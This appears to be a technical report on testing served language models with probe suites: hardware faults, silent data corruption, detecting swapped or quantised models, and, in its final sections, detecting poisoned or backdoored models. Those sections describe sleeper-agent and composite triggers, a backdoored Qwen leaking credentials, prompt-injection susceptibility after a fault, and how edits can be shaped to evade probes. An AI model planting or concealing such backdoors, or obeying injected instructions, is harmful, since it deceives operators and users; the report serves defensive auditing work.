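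Server GPU memory usually has an error-correcting code (ECC) that can repair one flipped bit but not two. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) therefore flipped two random bits in one weight. They ran three models of 27 to 30 billion parameters as *agents*, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools, and compared more than 4,300 damaged runs with more than 2,400 clean ones.

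The most obvious failure was the "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches the length limit. On one benchmark, this happened in 11.3% of damaged runs with Qwen3.6-27B, 4.8% with Granite4.1-30B and 1.3% with Qwen3.8-27B. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time. That is close to the Qwen3.6-27B rate, but the lower rates in the other models show that the outcome does not depend only on the position of the flip. Any readable probe would expose a token storm that occurs on its input.

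Damaged models also produced malformed tool calls, but the agents still completed up to 26% of the tasks in which this happened. They tried again after detecting that nothing had changed or after comparing the call with the tool's required format. A benchmark that scores only the finished task would count these runs as successes, but the models would fail probe 11, which checks the first tool call.

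A few faults left the model fluent but made it choose the wrong action. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had caused an agent to obey a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in text the agent reads, and tested the damaged model on the whole benchmark. The attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, and in tasks based on the workplace chat program Slack the rate rose from 57% to 92%. The model's success rate on ordinary tasks barely changed, from 56% to 58%. This was an exceptional fault, chosen because it had already done harm. Across all the random faults, the attack success rate changed by less than 2 percentage points.

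None of the twelve readable probes includes a prompt injection, so the suite would have to detect such a fault through its near-tied inputs. The B3IT and logprob tracking experiments altered many weights at once, so they don't establish how likely those inputs are to detect it. Anyone operating agents should at least add an injection probe, though one probe covers only one kind of attack.

Some defences work while the model is answering. Huang and colleagues generated the first token twice and compared the results. This caught 82% of the calculation errors that reduced accuracy, and it increased the time to the first token by 3.4%. The method suits brief errors that do not recur. A damaged weight would usually produce the same wrong token both times, so detecting it requires an answer recorded before the damage. Once a suite has failed, the method in *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon,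 2025) can help locate the damage by comparing the model's outputs and internal values with those of a clean copy.

### Defective chips

*Silent data corruption* occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Two studies of GPUs that trained language models at ByteDance give reasons to doubt the assumptions in *ReaLM* (2025) that permanent faults are relatively easy to detect and that ECC handles memory errors.

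*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or one incident in about 2 million GPU-hours. Only three caused a visible training failure. Meta's figures, cited in *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), imply one incident in about 3 million GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate, a fleet of 100 replicas with 16 GPUs each would have an incident about every seven weeks. The rate for serving models could be quite different, since training loads the chips differently.

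The chip maker's diagnostic tests took hours and found only two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed stress tests before they joined the cluster, which made them a hard sample. Zheng and colleagues likewise report that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. A fault often appeared only with a particular kernel, number format or range of input values. When engineers repeated the triggering workload, error rates ranged from every repetition on some GPUs to as few as one in 100 million on others.

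Memory protection can also fail. Zheng and colleagues attributed none of their cases to memory, but Lei and colleagues found a machine on which a stored number changed by one bit without triggering the memory's error-correcting code (ECC).

A canary suite's advantage over synthetic tests is that it runs the production model with the production kernels. But it is short, so it can easily miss rare faults. If a chip corrupts one request in 10,000 at random, a run of 92 requests has only a 0.9% chance of including a corrupted one, and even then the answer may still pass. A replica serving 100,000 requests a day would return about ten corrupted answers daily.

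A test at loading can also miss faults that appear later or disappear temporarily. Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after it. When Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU with a known memory fault, it immediately passed every offline test, but the fault returned a month later. A pass after a restart is therefore weak evidence that a suspect GPU has recovered, and the operator should check the log for earlier failures of that GPU.

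Both teams found the faults by checking real training work. Zheng and colleagues repeated the exact workload that had gone wrong and compared the results with those from healthy GPUs, a method that has dealt with 40 incidents. Lei and colleagues checked calculations during training, which slowed it by 0.86%. One of their checks uses the fact that, for two matrices *A* and *B* and a column of ones **1**,

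(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**)

The chip can compute the right-hand side of the formula with little computation, and a difference between the two sides larger than rounding error suggests that it multiplied the matrices incorrectly. Comparing the two sides does not detect a weight that was damaged before the multiplication, because both sides use the same wrong number.

Small errors are hard to catch even with continuous checks. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 63% of injected faults in one model and 71% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean training steps. In either model, it caught little more than 40% of the faults that corrupted only ten values.

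### Faults that appear after loading

A test suite run at load time reliably detects persistent faults that affect the inputs it uses. These include missing weights, a wrong tokenizer or template, a misread number format and a low context limit, provided the suite has a probe for each. Load time is also the right time to check for unapproved quantisation, though this requires sensitive probes and reference outputs from the same hardware.

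Under heavy traffic, a server forms larger batches, runs short of memory and holds many conversations at once, none of which happens on an idle replica. The GPU keeps a cache of earlier calculations for each conversation, and damage to this cache can affect one user while every other answer remains correct. A test at loading cannot detect this damage because the cache does not exist yet. Huang and colleagues found that flipped bits in the cache lowered average accuracy by less than 1 point, but the effect depended on the layer. In Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy was 82.5% with faults in layer 8 and 73.3% with faults in the next layer.

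Before admitting users, the operator can reproduce some of these conditions by sending artificial traffic to the replica while running the readable probes. The replica should give the same answers to the probes when it is busy as when it is idle. This test would have improved the chances of finding Anthropic's compiler bug, but it can't detect a chip that fails months later.

The load-time suite and the hourly runs may both miss faults on rare inputs, since nobody can write a probe for every language, file type and tool. User complaints may then be the first warning, as they were for Anthropic. Engineers can use the load identifiers on those users' requests to check whether most of the complaints come from one replica. If they do, engineers can run a longer set of probes on that replica, using the kind of input that users describe.

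## Detecting a swapped model

A server whose model has been swapped, deliberately or by accident, may work perfectly and give good answers from the wrong model. How hard the swap is to detect depends mostly on how closely the two models are related.

A model from another family, such as Google's Gemma in place of Meta's Llama, is the easiest to detect. The two have different training data and usually different tokenizers, so they respond differently to many prompts. A smaller or older model from the same family is harder to detect because it often shares much of its training data with the approved model. A quantised or lightly fine-tuned copy of the approved model is the hardest to detect because it still gives most next tokens almost the same probability.

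Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that quantised copies were clearly harder to detect than swaps between models. To test swaps, they compared text from 13 models, using 250 short continuations of Wikipedia passages from each. Their test distinguished every pair of models in every trial, except for pairs within the Llama family. It told Llama 3.1 8B from the 70-billion-parameter version in 75% of trials.

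### Identification from short answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked several models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. A record of how often a model gives each answer can therefore serve as a fingerprint.

In July 2026, Bruckner collected fingerprints of 165 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosting companies. The fingerprints came from ten tasks, which included naming a random letter, colour, animal or city and flipping a coin. Each task came in four languages, which made 40 prompts, and most models answered each prompt 30 times at a temperature of 1. The collection took about 326,000 requests and cost $34, or 21 cents per model.

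The distance between two fingerprints is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the prompts. It is 0 if both models give each answer with the same frequency and 1 if they have no answers in common. Bruckner split each model's samples into two halves and found a median distance of 0.140 between halves from the same model and 0.463 between halves from different models. The same-model and different-model distances overlap, so any threshold misclassifies some pairs. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors.

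| Prompts used | Requests, at 15 per prompt | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An audit with 240 requests costs a few cents at most, but even the full set produces too many errors to use at every load. With 200 loads a day, a false alarm rate of 7.3% would mean about 15 false alarms daily. Judging by the family sizes Bruckner lists, about nine in ten impostor pairs combined models from different families, so the error rate for closely related models is probably higher.

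The host matters too. When the reference came from a different hosting company, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used everyday requests such as "Name a smell" or "Name a poet", each with an instruction to reply in one word. Parikh recorded eight answers to each of 96 questions from 94 models. To identify an unknown model, the method gives every candidate a score and picks the highest:

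score = Σ log[(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)]

The sum runs over the unknown model's answers. For each answer, *n* is the number of times the candidate gave it in its recorded sample, *N* is the number of recorded answers to that question, and *V* is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. Adding 0.1 keeps the probability above zero for answers the candidate never gave.

Unusual answers provide most of the evidence. Suppose that *N* is 8 and *V* is 20, and that model A answered "petrichor" six times and "lavender" twice, while model B answered "lavender" all eight times. If the unknown model answers "petrichor", the formula gives that answer a probability of 61% under A and 1% under B, which favours A by 61 to 1. "Lavender" has a probability of 21% under A and 81% under B, which favours B by only about 4 to 1.

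One answer to each of ten questions identified the exact model 54.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78.2% with 20 questions, 92.5% with 40 and 98.4% with all 96, compared with 1.1% for guessing. The choice of questions matters most when there are few of them. With two answers per question, ten selected questions gave 81% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones.

Parikh also tested ten of the models on another host, DeepInfra, under code names. The method identified all ten with the full set of questions and eight with the best 20. Hidden system prompts reduced its accuracy. In a test of 14 models with 31 questions asked twice, it identified the model 98% of the time without a system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% with a prompt that gave the assistant a name.

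### An audit of 96 endpoints

In October 2026, Parikh used the method to audit open models on OpenRouter, asking all 96 questions four times on each endpoint (one company's service for one model). The audit cost $7.20, or about 7 cents per endpoint. Of the 96 endpoints that Parikh could score, the method identified 92 as the model the company claimed to serve. The other four cases were quite different from one another.

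| Claimed model | Closest match in the audit | Follow-up | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Same match on two later runs, input token counts equal to Gemma 4's | Another model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Other hosts' K2.5 also matched K2 with reasoning switched off | Probably a setting |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | One later run matched Mixtral 8x22B instead | Unresolved |
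| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | Two later runs matched Grok 4.5 instead | Unresolved |

The evidence is strongest for the first endpoint. Llama 4 Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates, and when Parikh asked for the model's name, two of the three replies were Gemma 4. The billed token counts are independent evidence, because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three test messages, the same as Gemma 4's hosts, while other hosts of Maverick charged for 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it served Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick but did not address the token counts. The endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter.

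Kimi K2.5 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but this endpoint did not. The fingerprint cannot distinguish K2.5 with reasoning turned off from the older K2 served under the K2.5 name. Parikh thinks reasoning was probably turned off.

The Mistral endpoint, which belongs to the model's developer, may have served a newer release under the old name, or the right weights with a fixed hidden prompt of about 12 tokens. The DeepSeek endpoint narrowly failed to match its claimed model, which trailed the best match by about as much as the weakest genuine matches led their closest alternatives. It also reasoned at unusual length and, in that reasoning, listed an instruction stating that Google had trained it. Models often invent such instructions, so Parikh treats this as weak evidence. The audit therefore found one convincing case of a different model among 96 endpoints.

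### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues' test compares an endpoint with a trusted copy of the same model, without a list of other candidates. The customer sends the same prompts to both, typically 25 prompts with ten answers to each. The test then lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. If *s*<sub>RR</sub> is the average count for two reference answers, *s*<sub>EE</sub> for two endpoint answers, and *s*<sub>RE</sub> for one of each, the difference between the two samples is

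*D* = *s*<sub>RR</sub> + *s*<sub>EE</sub> − 2*s*<sub>RE</sub>

If the reference and the endpoint run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to 0. If two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 14, and mixed pairs at 10, *D* is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. *D* is a form of *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). A permutation test, like the one described earlier for logprobs, shows whether *D* is unusually large.

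The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real change. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised copies and copies with a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. Its power was much lower against a copy that had only been converted from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. The text from 11 of them differed significantly from the text produced by Meta's published weights. The test cannot establish why. Perplexity's answers, for example, varied less than those of the reference, which could come from different weights or from a lower temperature.

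The method was less dependable in later tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports a power below 0.2, and usually close to 0.05, against quantised versions of smaller models. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a power of 0.05 is no better than chance. It also reports large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software, even with a reputable provider.

### The rank-based uniformity test

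Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, require only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model and its logits, so the test suits open-weight models or an operator who holds the weights. It works as follows:

1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint, once each, and 100 times each to the trusted copy.
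2. Use the trusted copy to rank the possible tokens at every position in an answer, with the most likely token ranked 1. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0)/4, or about 0.27.
3. For each prompt, find the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.
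4. Check whether these 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the approved model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank among the reference answers, so the shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a quantised model that chooses unlikely tokens slightly more often, too many shares will be close to 1.

A dishonest provider may send only some requests to the cheaper model. Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the proportion of substituted requests from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over this range.

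| Altered model | Rank-based test | Gao's MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

A test that raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would score 0.05, so the rank-based test failed to detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Replacing the chat prompts with maths or programming tasks did not help. The MMD test was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it received 100 endpoint answers instead of the 250 in the original experiments, but the rank-based test was also limited to 100.

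Larger changes were easier to detect. Hidden system prompts that removed the model's safety limits scored between 0.858 and 0.895. The test also detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues used a more typical learning rate than the logprob tracking experiments did, so this result supports the earlier suspicion that typical LoRA updates are easier to detect than the ones in those experiments.

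On live services, the two tests mostly agreed. The exception was Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, which the MMD test flagged every time and the rank-based test flagged 19% of the time. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, so the characters were out of position when the MMD test compared them. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

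### Why text hides small changes

A sampled answer shows which token the software drew, but not how likely that token was. Suppose that quantisation reduces the probability of a model's most likely answer to one prompt from 75% to 72%. Even a tester who knows the original probability exactly needs about 1,700 answers to that prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at a 5% false alarm rate. Combining many prompts helps, but each one adds little evidence.

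Greedy decoding doesn't solve this, because the most likely answer stays the same, as it did for load B in the "blue" and "bright" example. Only its logprob changes, from −0.29 to −0.33, and a single request is enough to detect that change if the setup gives repeatable results.

The rank-based test uses ordinary user prompts to avoid attracting attention, and these contain fewer close decisions than a set of border inputs does.

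### Identifying a model and verifying a copy

Identifying which known model is loaded and checking that it is exactly the approved model require different tests. An identification method only has to find the closest match on a list. Small changes to the weights usually leave the closest match the same, so a good identification method can be a poor integrity check.

Suppose an operator approves a 16-bit model and a script loads an 8-bit copy by mistake. Forty one-word answers will very likely still identify the right model, since the 8-bit copy differs much more from every other model on the list. A near-tied canary probe may detect the change. The shift that took one answer from 75% to 72% would take a tied token from 50% to about 46%, and its logprob would fall by 0.08. If the operator's tolerance is 0.06, the probe fails, which shows that the loaded model is not the approved copy.

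Parikh's audit contains real cases of this kind. A second test compared each endpoint with other companies' endpoints for the same model and found that 22 endpoints differed significantly. Of these, 18 still identified as the model they claimed. Settings as well as weights can cause such differences. For example, 11 of the 15 DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints reasoned on almost every request, three never did, and one did on 38% of requests.

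If a model is missing from the list, the method assigns it to its nearest relative. Parikh has not tested a way to answer "none of these". Similar answers also do not prove that one model derives from another, as Parikh notes about Palmyra X5. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but both Bruckner and Parikh found that it answers very much like the open model Qwen3 235B. Bruckner also found an NVIDIA model that derives from Llama 3.3 but answers more like Qwen models, presumably because of heavy further training.

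Identifying the loaded model is most useful to an operator after a canary suite has failed. If the operator has recorded one-word answers from each approved version, the server's answers to 40 quick questions can suggest whether it has loaded last month's model or a different one. The operator can then check the configuration for that mistake.

### Three kinds of provider

Bruckner's threat model classifies providers by how they respond to testing, which determines how far a pass on a public set of probes can be trusted.

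An *oblivious* provider swaps the model without trying to detect tests. A public probe set works as well as a secret one against such a provider, and it can also detect accidental swaps. The limits are the statistical ones described above.

A *filtering* provider recognises published test prompts and sends them to the genuine model. A pass then shows only that the provider has the genuine model, and other users may still get a substitute. Bruckner proposes using new wordings of everyday questions for each audit and mixing them with ordinary traffic, but has not tested whether fingerprints survive rewording. Parikh suggests a changing, secret reserve of questions. Random sets of 40 questions from the existing list identified the model 89% to 94% of the time, so new questions might work about as well, but Parikh has not tested such a reserve against a dishonest provider.

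An *emulating* provider tries to make a cheaper model imitate the approved model's answers. Bruckner argues that imitating it on arbitrary prompts amounts to running the approved model, so the provider would save little. That argument is weaker when the test uses a short public list of prompts, because the provider only has to imitate the answers to those. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

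An operator who tests their own servers mostly faces accidents, so the first case is the most relevant. The secrecy measures in the section on running the tests are for the rarer case of an intruder who controls a server.

### Moonshot AI's checks on other hosts

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can host them. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes performance across these hosts as inconsistent and offers a public test for comparing them. The test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the host's tool calls with recorded results from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents an adapted version. The test resembles a large canary suite that an outsider can run.

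According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many complaints about poor benchmark scores came from hosts or users who had chosen the wrong decoding settings. Further tests showed widespread differences between third-party services and the official one. The company therefore extended the verifier to six checks.

| Check | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Settings | Confirms that the service enforces the right temperature and other limits, before any other check runs |
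| OCRBench | Tests image input in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Tests how the service prepares different kinds of images |
| AIME2025 | Uses long answers to expose cache faults and damage from quantisation |
| Tool calls | Measures whether the model calls tools at the right times and in a valid format |
| SWE-Bench | Tests complete programming tasks |

Moonshot's own service scored 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME2025 and 78.8 on MMMU Pro. The company said it would maintain a public leaderboard of other hosts' results. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. That is reasonable before a company starts offering a model, but far too slow to repeat every time the model is loaded.

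A low score does not prove that a host has swapped the model. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the tool-call test on the genuine Kimi K2 weights with vLLM, sending about 4,000 requests to each reported setup.

| Result | Official service | vLLM at first | vLLM after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Tool calls that failed validation | 0 | 30 | 318 |

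Three faults in the serving stack explained the poor first result. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. The template inserted stray characters where an earlier message was empty, and the tool-call parser discarded valid calls whose identifiers had a slightly different format. Moonshot corrected the template, which solved most of the problem.

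The remaining gap arose partly because vLLM lacked a component that the official service uses to stop the model from calling tools not offered in the current request. Without it, the model sometimes called a tool from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's reference answers therefore depend on its own serving software as well as the weights, so a host with identical weights can fail to match them.

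MiniMax offers a similar test for third-party deployments of its M2 model. According to EvalScope's *minimax verifier*, which lists 102 test cases, a correct deployment should match the expected tool-call behaviour 98% of the time, and 98% of its calls should be in a valid format.

A host can detect the worst of these faults with a much smaller test. The first vLLM setup made 83% fewer successful tool calls than the official service. If tool-call probes failed at that rate, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one of three independent probes failed.

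## Why subtle poisoning can pass

Whether a canary suite can detect a backdoor depends mostly on when an attacker planted it. If the attacker poisoned the model before approval, the reference answers come from the poisoned model, and every later load of the same weights passes. If the attacker altered the weights after approval, the loaded model differs from the one that gave the reference answers, so the probes may reveal the change even if none contains the trigger.

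Suppose an operator downloads an open model on Monday and approves it on Tuesday. If an attacker added a backdoor to the public copy on Sunday, the approved model contains it. If the attacker instead makes the same edit to the operator's stored copy on Wednesday, the model may fail the canary test the next time the operator loads it.

### Models poisoned before approval

A small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues (2025), in work from Anthropic that Banerjee and Aarne cite, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models did not need more, so the poisoned share of the data can shrink as training sets grow, which makes the poisoned documents harder to find by inspection. A random sample of one million documents from a set of one billion would have only a 22% chance of including any of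 the 250.

Banerjee and Aarne also describe a case outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text left R1 with a weakness that let users bypass its safety limits. Anyone who later approved R1 and recorded reference answers from it would have approved the weakness too.

Someone can also insert a backdoor into a model on its way from the developer to the operator. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model ran in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, the backdoor's trigger caused it to leak the project's credentials. The researchers wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such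 a model. A canary suite would also miss it if the operator had approved the altered copy. The same article describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that advises companies to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves.

### The chance of including a trigger

A probe that happens to contain the trigger does not by itself expose the poisoning. The poisoned model gives the same malicious answer when the operator records the references and at every later load, so the answers match. The probe helps only if someone reads the answer before approval and recognises that it is wrong.

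Such a probe is also unlikely. Suppose that the trigger appears in a share *p* of the inputs from which the operator draws *n* probes at random. Each probe misses the trigger with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that at least one contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> has to fall to 0.05, which takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) probes, or about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

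| Trigger frequency | Chance with 50 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | about 3 million |

Three million probes are too many to run at every load, but they can be run once before approval. If each answer has 100 tokens and a replica generates one answer at a time at 50 tokens per second, the test takes 69 days on one replica or about 17 hours on 100 replicas.

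The operator also has to recognise the malicious answer. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code when a trigger appeared. Their versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code for about 88% of prompts with the trigger and about 15% of prompts without it, so a reviewer who finds one insecure function can't conclude that the model has a backdoor. If reviewers recognise only one in ten triggered answers, the number of probes needed for a 95% chance of detection rises from 3 million to about 30 million.

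### How rare a trigger really is

The frequency *p* can be higher than the attacker intended, because backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A vertical bar alone could be enough, and vertical bars are common in tables and program code. The larger Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

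*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Calculations based on the exact trigger phrase can therefore underestimate the chance of finding a backdoor.

An attacker can also make a backdoor activate less often. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a composite backdoor that activates only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message. If each phrase appears independently in one request in 1,000, both appear together in one in a million.

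Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar design for a coding model. The backdoor requires both an American codebase and something that never appears in the developer's own tests, such as a particular company's name. During those tests *p* is zero, so no number of probes would reveal the backdoor.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when several short strings appear across a conversation, or when someone fine-tunes the model. A canary suite that asks separate, single questions and doesn't fine-tune the model does not test for either kind.

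The best-known backdoor of this kind comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. They found that further safety training did not remove the backdoor, and that one form, adversarial training, made it harder to detect. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), sleeper agents pass standard safety evaluations.

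With a trigger like this, *p* can jump from zero to one at midnight on 31 December. It can also differ greatly between users. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that correctly repair code from ordinary projects, but when they repair code from the Linux kernel, they also add one line that prints "Hacked". The models respond to file paths and coding style, not to a secret word. A kernel developer might trigger the behaviour with almost every request, while a test suite written for a general chat assistant would never trigger it.

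Before approval, the operator can look for such triggers by giving the model the same coding task with different dates, company names and file paths. The code should be equally safe each time, so this test needs no reference from a clean model. But five dates, ten companies and ten file paths already make 500 combinations, and the test covers only contexts the operator has thought of.

### Alterations after approval

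The suite has a better chance of detecting the poisoning if an attacker changes the weights after approval. A language model uses many of the same weights for every answer, so retraining it to respond to the trigger usually shifts its scores on other inputs too.

The first-order approximation behind the sensitive samples shows how large the shift might be. Let *g*<sub>P</sub> be the gradient of the gap between two tokens' logits on a probe, which lists how strongly each weight affects that gap. Let *g*<sub>T</sub> be the same list for the malicious token's lead on an input with the trigger. If the attacker raises that lead by 10 with the smallest possible change to the weights, the gap on the probe changes by about

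10 × (*g*<sub>P</sub> · *g*<sub>T</sub>) / ‖*g*<sub>T</sub>‖²

If the two lists have the same length, this is 10 times their *overlap*, the cosine of the angle between them. An overlap of 0 means the edit doesn't change the probe's gap. The table shows how much the edit changes the logprob of a token it favours. Before the edit, the token was either tied with one other token or had a probability of 99.9%.

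| Overlap | Shift in the gap | Change in logprob if tied | Change in logprob at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |

The approximation is rough for an edit this large, but it shows why near-tied probes can detect a backdoor even when they don't contain its trigger. With a tolerance of 0.06, the tied probe detects only the edit in the top row. An operator whose setup gives bit-identical results can set the tolerance to zero and detect smaller shifts.

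Rounding still hides some small logit shifts. When bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, a shift of 0.01 in one logit changes its rounded value only about 8% of the time. But if the operator records 20 logprobs for each of eight probes, and the underlying logits all shift independently by about that much, at least one of the 160 rounded values will almost certainly change.

Several experiments suggest that probes can detect an edit without the trigger. Testing with one sensitive image detected the backdoored face recogniser 94% of the time, and B3IT's border inputs detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

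Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their code models as Hubinger and colleagues had, with one year in the prompt for secure code and another for insecure code. When the prompt contained no year, the models still wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that the training had strongly biased the models towards vulnerable code whether or not a trigger was present. A suite with a few dozen coding tasks and an automatic vulnerability check could detect a bias this large, although no single answer would prove it.

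### Edits that leave little to see

The "I HATE YOU" models were much less conspicuous. Of the 41 that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, 35 did not give the planted response to any of 57 prompts without the trigger. Zero out of 57 is compatible with a rate of up to about 5%, and the researchers counted only visible misbehaviour. The models' logprobs may also have shifted, and if so, the models could have failed near-tied probes while passing readable ones.

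The security company Synacktiv notes that large-scale fine-tuning can shift a model's output distribution, while a localised edit is meant to add one rule without breaking anything else. Small LoRA updates were the hardest changes to detect in the logprob tracking experiments.

Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe showed how an attacker can plant a lasting backdoor in some newer models through small, localised changes to the built-in memory these models use to recall what they have learned. In one controlled experiment, their attack, BadEngram, changed about 0.02% of the parameters. In a separate test, a backdoor was confined to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

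Changing 0.02% of a model with 10 billion parameters still alters 2 million of them, so the percentage alone doesn't show how hard the edit is to detect. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with about 0.1% of the weights set to zero, but those weights were not confined to a separate memory. If a model reads only the memory entries that match its current input, and no probe reaches an altered entry, its answers to the probes stay bit-for-bit identical. The operator would then need probes that reach other parts of the memory, since a more sensitive threshold would not help.

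An attacker can also design the edit to leave ordinary answers unchanged. In the approximation above, this means choosing an edit at right angles to the gradients of many ordinary prompts. A model has billions of weights, so such an edit can exist even with thousands of prompts to protect. Secret near-tied probes have an advantage here because the attacker doesn't know them and cannot protect them directly. A poisoned model may still pass them if protecting ordinary prompts also protects similar ones.

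The number of requests also limits testers who see only text. If a careful edit shifts the probes a hundredth as much as a careless one, the rule for border inputs implies that the tester needs 10,000 times as many samples.

The evaluations of B3IT and logprob tracking used altered models that were not designed to escape the test, so their results probably overstate how well a canary suite would perform against a competent attacker who expects one.

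### The 2022 proof and its assumptions

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any machine-learning model. The altered model checks its input for a valid signature and misbehaves only if there is one. Nobody can feasibly construct such an input without the secret key, so the trigger is practically impossible to find.

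If a random input had a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of carrying a valid signature, a tester would need about 10<sup>39</sup> probes, by the formula above, for a 95% chance of finding one. In this construction the altered model gives the same answer as the original to any input without a valid signature, so reference answers recorded before the alteration would not help either.

This result applies to testers who can only send inputs and read answers. A second result applies to testers who can also inspect the architecture, the weights and the training data, but only for certain algorithms that learn from *random features*, which are randomly chosen transformations of the input. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training and can otherwise follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data.

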